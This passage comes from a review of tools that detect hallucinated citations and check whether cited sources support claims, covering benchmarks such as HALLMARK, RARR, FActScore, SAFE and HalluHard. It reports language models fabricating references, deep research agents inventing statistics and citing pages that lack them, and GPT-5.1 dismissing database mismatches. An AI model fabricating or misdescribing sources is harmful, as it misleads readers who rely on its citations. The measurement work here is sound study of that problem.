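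where b is the base rate. The first factor depends on the checker and the second on the list. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2%, the ratio is 9.5 × 1/49, or about one correct flag for every five false alarms. A different base rate changes every checker's precision but not their order, as long as their detection and false positive rates stay the same.

The most precise checker isn't always the best choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the models used alone, but it misses half of the fakes. Opus 4.7 raises about 12 more false alarms than Gemini 2.5 Pro for each extra fake it finds, which many people would accept. GPT-5.1 with lookups raises about 260 more than Opus 4.7 for each extra fake it finds.

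*HALLMARK* uses 2% as a plausible rate for conference submissions, but the true rate is often lower. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.39% for arXiv in August 2025. At that rate, only about one flag in ten would be correct, even with the two-stage system.

Hallucinated citations are more common in lists written by a chatbot, so a larger share of a checker's flags will be correct. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten commercial models generate 69,557 citations in four academic fields and searched for them in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Between 11.4% and 56.8% were hallucinated, depending on the model, field and prompt. If 30% of the citations in a list were hallucinated, 72% of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct, and even DeepSeek-V3.2 would reach 36%. A checker that raises too many false alarms for a journal editor could therefore still suit someone who has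 just asked a chatbot for sources.

Naser also trained a small classifier that uses only the text of a citation, without a database lookup. Its AUC was 0.83 on citations from models left out of its training. Invented citations evidently still differ from real ones in form, and a classifier like this could be a first filter that takes little compute.

Combining models doesn't remove the problem, partly because they make some of the same errors. *HALLMARK* tested a majority vote, flagging an entry when at least seven of the 12 models did. This gave a detection rate of 77.9% and a false positive rate of 19.1%, both worse than Opus 4.7 alone. *HALLMARK* also reports that it had wrongly labelled 52 real papers as hallucinated. When three models judged those papers without seeing the labels, their majority verdict was right on only a third of them, compared with 97.5% of 80 documented fakes.

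### Why lookups raised false alarms

GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged more genuine references when they had database access. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Sonnet 4.6's rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could use bibtex-updater, in runs from the same date. In the CiteCheck tests, however, web search improved every model's score.

The cause was that the models, when told to cross-reference an entry, tended to flag it as soon as one database had no match. Every database has gaps. Crossref registers DOIs, and none of the genuine ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS papers in the benchmark's public sets has one in its entry. arXiv holds only what authors choose to post there. If three databases each lacked 30% of genuine works, independently of one another, 66% of genuine works would be missing from at least one of them and only 3% from all three.

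To isolate the effect, the team searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every entry's title and applied three different rules to the same results, without using a language model.

| Flag the entry if its title is missing from | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two of the three | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three | 25.1% | 4.9% |

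The strictest rule nearly eliminates false alarms but catches little, because many faulty entries have a real title with something else wrong. Finding those requires comparing the entry with the database record. The remedy is to flag a reference only if none of the databases has it or a record contradicts it, for example by naming other authors, and to leave everything else for a person to check. bibtex-updater does this, with a detection rate of 82.0% and a false positive rate of 5.1%.

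A checker must also treat a failed search as inconclusive. If it treats an error message as "no record found", it will flag genuine works whenever a database is down. Failed searches affected the team's own tests. Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key, and OpenAlex had begun to require a key in early 2026. With valid keys and slower requests, the share of entries with at least one unfinished search fell from 53.7% to 10.0%.

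Lookups work much better where the databases cover the literature well. In the test closest to what an ordinary user does, the team had GPT-5.1 check 341 journal citations that ChatGPT had produced for William Walters and Esther Wilder's 2023 study, half of which were faulty. From memory, GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the faulty citations and wrongly flagged 28.5% of the genuine ones. With bibtex-updater as a tool, it caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 4.5%, leaving 22 citations undecided. The same combination had wrongly flagged 47.0% of the genuine machine-learning papers.

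A model may also disregard what a lookup finds. In another test, the team ran bibtex-updater on every entry and put its findings into GPT-5.1's prompt. This cut the false positive rate from 41.1% to 14.4%. But the model caught only 48% of the papers listed under the wrong authors, while bibtex-updater alone had caught 98.5%. GPT-5.1 often dismissed reported mismatches as possible database errors.

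### The two-stage system

The two-stage system limits the language model to the hard cases:

1. bibtex-updater checks every entry and labels it verified, hallucinated or uncertain.
2. A language model with up to five lookups examines only the uncertain ones.
3. If the model can't decide either, the entry counts as flagged.

In the main test, the first stage settled 882 of the 1,119 entries. Sonnet 4.6 received the other 237, classified 151 as hallucinated and 2 as valid, and left 84 undecided. The full system caught 99.0% of the faulty entries and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones.

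Sonnet 4.6 made almost no difference to this result. All but two of the 237 uncertain entries ended up flagged, so a rule that flagged every one would have done about as well, with at most two more false alarms. That rule works here because at least nine in ten of the uncertain entries were faulty. On an ordinary list, most uncertain entries would be genuine works that the databases lack. This test hardly measures whether a language model would clear those, which is the important question for a user.

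Another reason the team calls the result an upper bound is that its members developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly mirror the program's own checks. They also included a genuine entry only if at least two databases had its title, which favours any program that relies on databases.

The false positive rate was higher on a second public set of 831 entries, at 5.8%. On biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater could not decide on 71% of the genuine entries. The complete system caught 97.5% of the faulty entries but also flagged 18.9% of the genuine entries. At that rate, the list of 1,000 references would produce 185 false alarms instead of 36.

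### Papers newer than the model

The team collected 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, a period partly or wholly beyond the models' training cutoffs, to see how models treat unfamiliar papers. They compared the false positive rates on these papers with the rates on papers from 2021 to 2023. The rates for the two Claude models come from the May runs.

| Model | Training cutoff | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
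|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 at the latest | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 at the latest | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 at the latest | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1 flagged 99.3% of the genuine papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is 11 months later, flagged 56.8% of them. A later cutoff helps, but the cutoff doesn't explain all the false alarms, since GPT-5.4 also flagged 28% of the papers from 2024.

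The two Claude models held steady, possibly because they had seen these papers in training. To check, the team gave each model the title and year of 150 of the papers and asked for the authors and venue. Opus 4.7 named most of the authors correctly for 29% of the papers. It still accepted 84% of the papers it couldn't recall, so it doesn't assume an unfamiliar paper is fake. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the authors and flagged 92% of the papers. Asking the indirect question repeatedly would probably also have cast doubt on most of the genuine papers whose authors a model couldn't name, and even for Opus 4.7 that was about seven in ten.

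The later cutoffs did not prevent false alarms on papers from 2026. All 11 models that the team tested on genuine biomedical papers from that year flagged at least 94% of them, usually because they took the date to be in the future. On papers from 2021 to 2023, Opus 4.7 flagged 12.5% and GPT-5.1 flagged 10.5%. A checker that knows today's date would avoid the crudest of these errors, but database access doesn't fully solve the problem, because Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. In a test of 18 checkers, some with database access, 15 flagged all 35 genuine arXiv preprints from February 2026.

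The team also tried reminding the model in the prompt that it had a training cutoff and should answer "uncertain" about anything it couldn't recall with confidence. GPT-5.1 then stopped flagging genuine new papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new entries and 53% of the old ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the new entries and 9% of the old, and its false positive rate fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. The reminder hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers.

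### The errors that get through

The models most often missed two types of error: real papers cited with another paper's authors, and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". The median model caught 52% of the first type and 67% of the second, compared with at least 81% of every other main type. Catching either type, like catching other metadata errors, requires remembering a particular paper exactly.

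bibtex-updater has almost the opposite profile. It caught nearly all the swapped authors in the main set but only 44% of the invented venues, which GPT-5.1 and the two Claude models always caught. It also missed most author lists with names left out.

Swapped authors were even harder to catch in citations that ChatGPT had actually produced. GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and bibtex-updater each caught at most a quarter of them, though the sample had only 12. Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty citations written by GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those written by GPT-4, which invented fewer works and more often got a detail of a real one wrong. If that trend has continued, current chatbots make fewer but subtler citation errors.

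The benchmark's altered entries are an imperfect guide to real errors. More than one field is wrong in 79% of the documented real cases, compared with 13% of the entries that a program altered, so a checker has more chances to notice a real error. But GPT-5.1 caught only 66% of the entries that a language model had invented, compared with 85% of the altered ones.

### What counts as a hallucinated citation

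A citation that gives the wrong conference for a real paper is incorrect, but people disagree on whether it is hallucinated. According to *HALLMARK*, area chairs at ICML 2026, who oversee the reviewing of papers, were told to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a remotely similar title. A wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors did not qualify. ICLR (2026), in its retrospective on that year's reviewing, also counts as hallucinated any citation with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".

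Researchers are no more consistent. Shi and colleagues define hallucinated citations as entirely fabricated references, yet CiteAudit's label "fake" also covers metadata errors.

The choice affects which checker looks best. Four of the 14 error types in *HALLMARK* are inaccurate descriptions of real works: the wrong conference, a preprint cited as published, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. They make up 139 of the 519 faulty entries in the second public set. The team scored 20 checkers on that set in three ways, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a checker's verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

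| Treatment of the four types | Two-stage system | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count a flag as a false alarm | 0.668 | 0.688 |

When flags on real works count as false alarms, 16 of the 20 checkers change rank, and bibtex-updater overtakes the two-stage system. The two-stage system loses more because it flags 99% of these entries, while bibtex-updater flags 60%.

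Even this comparison probably understates how much depends on the definition. Several of the other ten types, which the team describes as works that don't exist, are real papers with one field changed, such as the year, venue or authors. Those are metadata errors as well, since a reader could find the paper by its title. ICML's instructions explicitly exclude swapped authors, but the team counted them as hallucinations in all three scorings.

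Samar Ansari analyzed 100 citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and classified 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted, according to Rao and colleagues. A venue that adopted the narrow definition might have to exclude some of the 27.

### Screening a whole conference

ICLR automatically screened references for its 2026 conference, which received 19,525 valid submissions. A program extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. ICLR reports a "significant false positive rate" without giving a number. Some false positives occurred because authors had translated a non-English title into English, so the title matched no record. Zhao and colleagues also list non-English journals and media outlets among the sources that make unmatched references hard to interpret.

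Area chairs reviewed the references the program flagged, and then the programme chairs checked all of them by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organisers rejected papers without full review if they had confirmed hallucinated references, and let authors appeal. ICLR rejected 779 submissions for violations of procedure or content, but it doesn't say how many of these were rejected because of their references.

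If a paper has 50 references, all genuine, and a checker wrongly flags 3.7% of genuine references, independently of one another, the paper has roughly an 85% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.963^50). Screening 19,525 such papers would produce about 36,000 false alarms. To flag only one clean paper in ten, the checker would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%. In practice, errors cluster in particular papers, so fewer papers would be affected, but none of the checkers in the main *HALLMARK* test comes near 0.2%.

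Some authors would face more of these false alarms than others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false positive rate for genuine papers was 44% for ICML, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. All the AAAI and CVPR entries have DOIs, and none of the others do. The team therefore recommends that each flag show which databases the checker searched and what each returned, and that authors be able to clear a flag by supplying a working identifier or a database record.

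After confirming that a reference doesn't exist, organisers still have to decide what to do about it. During final checks of papers already accepted for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. An automated system had flagged the papers, and senior organisers had confirmed each flag. The programme chairs rejected the papers, and ACL's executive later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process.

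## Checking whether the source supports the claim

A reference checker like the one ICLR used looks for the cited work in an index, but checking whether the work supports a claim requires reading it. Zhao and colleagues audited references partly because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Checking other claims means extracting each one, finding evidence about it and comparing the two.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the right paper with the right details, but SimpleQA's creators required questions whose answers do not change over time.

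### One paragraph, three claims

A support check usually takes four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Open the cited source, or search for evidence if the text cites nothing.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
4. Revise the text.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses a short paragraph about noses as a worked example. According to the paragraph, the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, and switches to prevent a buildup of mucus. A search finds an article on the nasal cycle.

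| Claim | Evidence in the article | Verdict | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nose switches between nostrils | One nostril becomes congested while the other clears | Supported | Keep |
| It switches about every 45 minutes during sleep | An average of about two hours, from a small 2016 study | Contradicted, if the average also holds for sleep | "About every two hours on average" |
| Switching prevents a buildup of mucus | None | Not settled | Search again or delete |

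Gao and colleagues give a slightly different revision. It changes 45 minutes to two hours but keeps "when you sleep", so it still claims more than the article supports. It also keeps the claim about mucus.

When a text has citations, the choice in step 2 matters because a true claim can cite a paper that never mentions it. Opening the cited source tests whether the citation is right, while a wide search tests only whether the claim is true.

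### Researching and revising

RARR is a system that finds sources for text a model has already written. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, writes questions that cover the text, and the program searches Google for each one and keeps the best four-sentence passage. PaLM then compares the answer implied by the text with the answer implied by the passage, and edits the text only if they disagree. In a test without this comparison, PaLM made needless changes. One text described starfish reaching the Great Barrier Reef on ocean currents, and PaLM changed the currents to ballast water because the passage named ballast water as a common route for invasive species.

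Human raters judged what share of the sentences the retrieved passages fully supported, and whether the revision kept the original's intent. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing model.

| Text | Supported before editing | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35% | 43% | 48% | 90% | 16% |
| Chains of reasoning | 25% | 32% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
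| Replies in a conversation | 13% | 28% | 49% | 96% | 40% |

The EFEC editor raised its support score mainly by cutting text, often down to a single sentence. An editor could score 100% on support by replacing the text with its source, so the score means little without a measure of what the editor removed.

More than half of the sentences in each set still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because RARR tends to keep claims it can't find evidence for. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence fully supported them, and these edits kept 88% of the text. They suspect that better searching would close much of the gap between RARR's edits and the hand edits.

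Correcting one claim can also make a text contradict itself. RARR changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

### The same model with and without a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that best isolates the value of an outside source. A model answers a question, looks for problems with its answer and corrects it, for up to three rounds. In one version, it can search Google and read up to 400 characters from the top page. In the other, the prompt is the same but the model writes the evidence itself. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on 500 questions from each of three sets. The text-davinci-003 model is slightly older than GPT-3.5.

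| Questions | Model | First answer | Checked from memory | Checked with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | GPT-3.5 | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Google searches | text-davinci-003 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Trivia | GPT-3.5 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Trivia | text-davinci-003 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Questions that combine several facts | GPT-3.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Questions that combine several facts | text-davinci-003 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

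On average, checking with search raised GPT-3.5's score by 6.7 points and text-davinci-003's by 5.4. Checking from memory raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.5 points and lowered text-davinci-003's by 0.4. Search helped GPT-3.5 least on trivia, where a vote among ten of its own answers did as well as checking with search (75.4%). Trivia questions mostly concern facts that appear often in training data.

Search also turned some right answers into wrong ones. When Gou and colleagues used the answer key to limit corrections to wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored 69.6% on the Google questions instead of 62.0%. The 7.6-point difference means the ordinary check changed at most about one right answer in seven to a wrong one.

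Checking from memory worked better on arithmetic, where a model can redo the calculation. GPT-3.5 wrote short programs to solve school math problems and got 72.5% right. Checking the programs by running them raised this to 78.2%, and checking them without running them raised it to 77.0%.

### Scoring a long text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the first three steps into the measure that the chain-of-verification experiments used for biographies. If A is the list of single claims in a text and C is a trusted source, here Wikipedia, the score is

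f = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

Checking each claim separately matters because sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

Paid checkers compared model-written biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so its citations did not help distinguish the two.

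To avoid paying human checkers, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge each claim, first without any source text and then with Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

| Biographies by | Score from human checkers | ChatGPT judging from memory | ChatGPT judging with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

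When ChatGPT checked claims from memory, it accepted most of the false ones and ranked its own biographies as the most accurate, although the human checkers had ranked Perplexity's highest. With the Wikipedia passages, its ranking matched the human one and its scores came within seven points of the human scores. These gaps are between total scores, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out, so ChatGPT misjudged individual claims more often than you would think from the table.

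Google DeepMind's Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits a text into claims, runs up to five searches for each and judges whether the results support it. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that the judge was GPT-3.5. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If SAFE and the humans were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time and the humans about 79%.

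The team called this performance superhuman. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word may only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", as VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports. His objection seems right, because the raters were crowd workers. The comparison shows that SAFE beat hurried checking, but not how it compares with a professional fact-checker. The 93% is also an optimistic estimate, because SAFE and the raters could have made the same mistake.

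### Medical, legal and research answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a pipeline that checks whether cited sources support the statements in a model's answer. The paper applies it to seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, covering about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

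Those last two figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7^5). Finding one unsupported statement is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the answer carefully.

HalluHard gives more recent figures and compares models with and without search. Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-ups each, and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. For each claim, their judge, GPT-5 mini, searches the web, opens pages and PDF files, and assesses the reference and the content separately. A claim counts as hallucinated if either fails. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, excluding programming, which the team scored differently.

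| Questions | GPT-5.2, memory | GPT-5.2, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, memory | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |

Search helped a great deal in four of the six comparisons. On legal cases, Opus gained less and GPT-5.2 got slightly worse. For the research papers, where the team also reports the two verdicts separately, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. With search, then, both models nearly always cited a real paper, but GPT-5.2 still misdescribed about half of what it cited.

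Fan and colleagues give two reasons. Titles and authors appear all over the web, but a paper's details are usually only in its full text. The models also could not open PDFs from the links they found. Opus cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, models declined to answer more often when asked about an invented paper or artwork than about a real but obscure one. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model retains some information about the obscure paper, so a guess about it has a chance of being right. The model may have enough information to cite such a paper but not enough to describe its contents.

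### Reports by deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times and combine the results into a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role in *Cited but Not Verified*. Their program matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages, and a model judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

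| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents searched more. With a limit of two searches or other tool calls, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute this drop to information overload, meaning the models mixed up facts from too many pages.

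The scoring method may explain part of the fall. It judges each sentence against each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail against both. Longer searches should produce more of these sentences. A citation at the end of a passage also counts for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not be meant to support. The sample may also be small. The study mentions 130 queries, but the share of queries on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model.

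Other tests of such agents give very different figures. Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from the first benchmark, so differences in the questions can't explain the whole gap. Figures from different studies therefore don't show whether one agent is better than another.

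Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where errors enter a report. They studied three open-source systems in which several models pass text to one another. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and one, the orchestrator, writes or assembles the final report. The team measured citation recall, which is the share of sentences needing a citation that cite sources supporting them. They traced each failure to the model that caused it, and separated fabrications, which nothing in that model's input supported, from missing or incomplete citations.

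| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were fabrications | Fabricated share of all claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column multiplies the error rate by the share of errors that were fabrications, so it is only a rough guide. MS-Agent had half the recall of AI-Q but probably fabricated less, so a low recall does not necessarily mean more fabrication. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents, so a reader could not check claims that may have been true. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a statistic and cited a page that did not contain it.

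Models that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, in as few as 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent. In AI-Q, the model that summarised all the search results together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the notes, which raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

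### How often the judge is wrong

Most of the figures above depend on a language model's verdicts. Several teams compared these with human judgements.

| Judge | What it read | Human comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Search snippets | Crowd workers, about 16,000 claims | 72% |
| SAFE | Search snippets | Two postgraduates, about 120 claims | 82% |
| OpenAI model with web search | Results of its own searches | The same 120 claims | 85% |
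| HalluHard's judge | Full text, including PDF files | The same 120 claims | 88% |
| Hirsch and colleagues' judge | The text that each model had received | Graduate students, 50 sentences | 76% |

The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims, so the best judge came fairly close to human performance. The 76% figure is harder to compare because that judge chose among six labels instead of two.

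A judge's errors distort the totals. If the judge wrongly flags a share e of supported claims and misses the same share of unsupported ones, and the true rate of unsupported claims is r, the measured rate is

m = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

If e is 12%, the measured 29.5% for Opus with search would correspond to a true rate of about 23%. The two error rates are probably not equal, but an absolute rate from such a study could easily be off by several points. These errors are far too small to explain the drop of more than 50 points that search produced for Opus.

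### Where the check breaks

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove the context needed to check them. "It premiered on 24 February 2014" can't be checked without the name of the television series. Fan and colleagues gave up on splitting answers about programming because the judge would search for a function, find nothing and call it invented, even though the answer had defined it. Splitting can also hide an error. If a text falsely says that one event caused another, a checker that tests only whether each event happened will pass the claim when both did.

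Many checkers also read too little. RARR keeps four sentences for each question, and the topic check by Onweller and colleagues uses only 5,000 characters of each page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two errors SAFE made by relying on search snippets. SAFE rejected a true claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in many plays, although his Wikipedia page describes them in several paragraphs. It also accepted a false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after its searches repeatedly returned the same misleading snippets. Abstracts can mislead in the same way, because a qualification that undermines the claim may appear only in the full paper.

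The wording of a search can favour the claim. Gao and colleagues tested the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." A search for the sentence itself found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that put South Carolina ahead. Curated evidence can also improve a verdict, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The study found that fifteen models struggled to reproduce the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 political claims.

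Models often make the same errors when they answer from memory, so a judge may share the writer's errors. Opening the source reduces this risk, but two similar models may still misread a passage in the same way. GPT-5 mini wrote the chapters of MS-Agent's reports and also judged those reports. Adding a second judge from another company would be a sensible precaution. The human comparison covered only sentences from AI-Q, so it included none from MS-Agent.

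Finally, the source may be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several directing awards for *Kick*, citing a news article that did not support this. A table elsewhere listed only one. Perplexity repeated the error, and a judge that found only the wrong sentence would have marked the claim as supported. A reliable page can also mislead. RARR changed a true statement that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992, replacing NBC with MeTV, a channel that shows reruns.

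Checking is harder when a language model wrote the source. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a searching model invented a claim, and the note-writer and orchestrator then passed it on accurately. Comparing the report with the notes would not reveal the error, so the checker has to go back to the original page. Even this may not be enough if a language model also wrote that page, because it could contain invented claims too.

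A source can also be accurate but wrong for the reader. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a health source supports a claim from whether the study's design, date and participants suit the reader's situation. A trial in healthy young men might fully support a sentence about a drug's safety but still be poor evidence for a pregnant woman deciding whether to take it.
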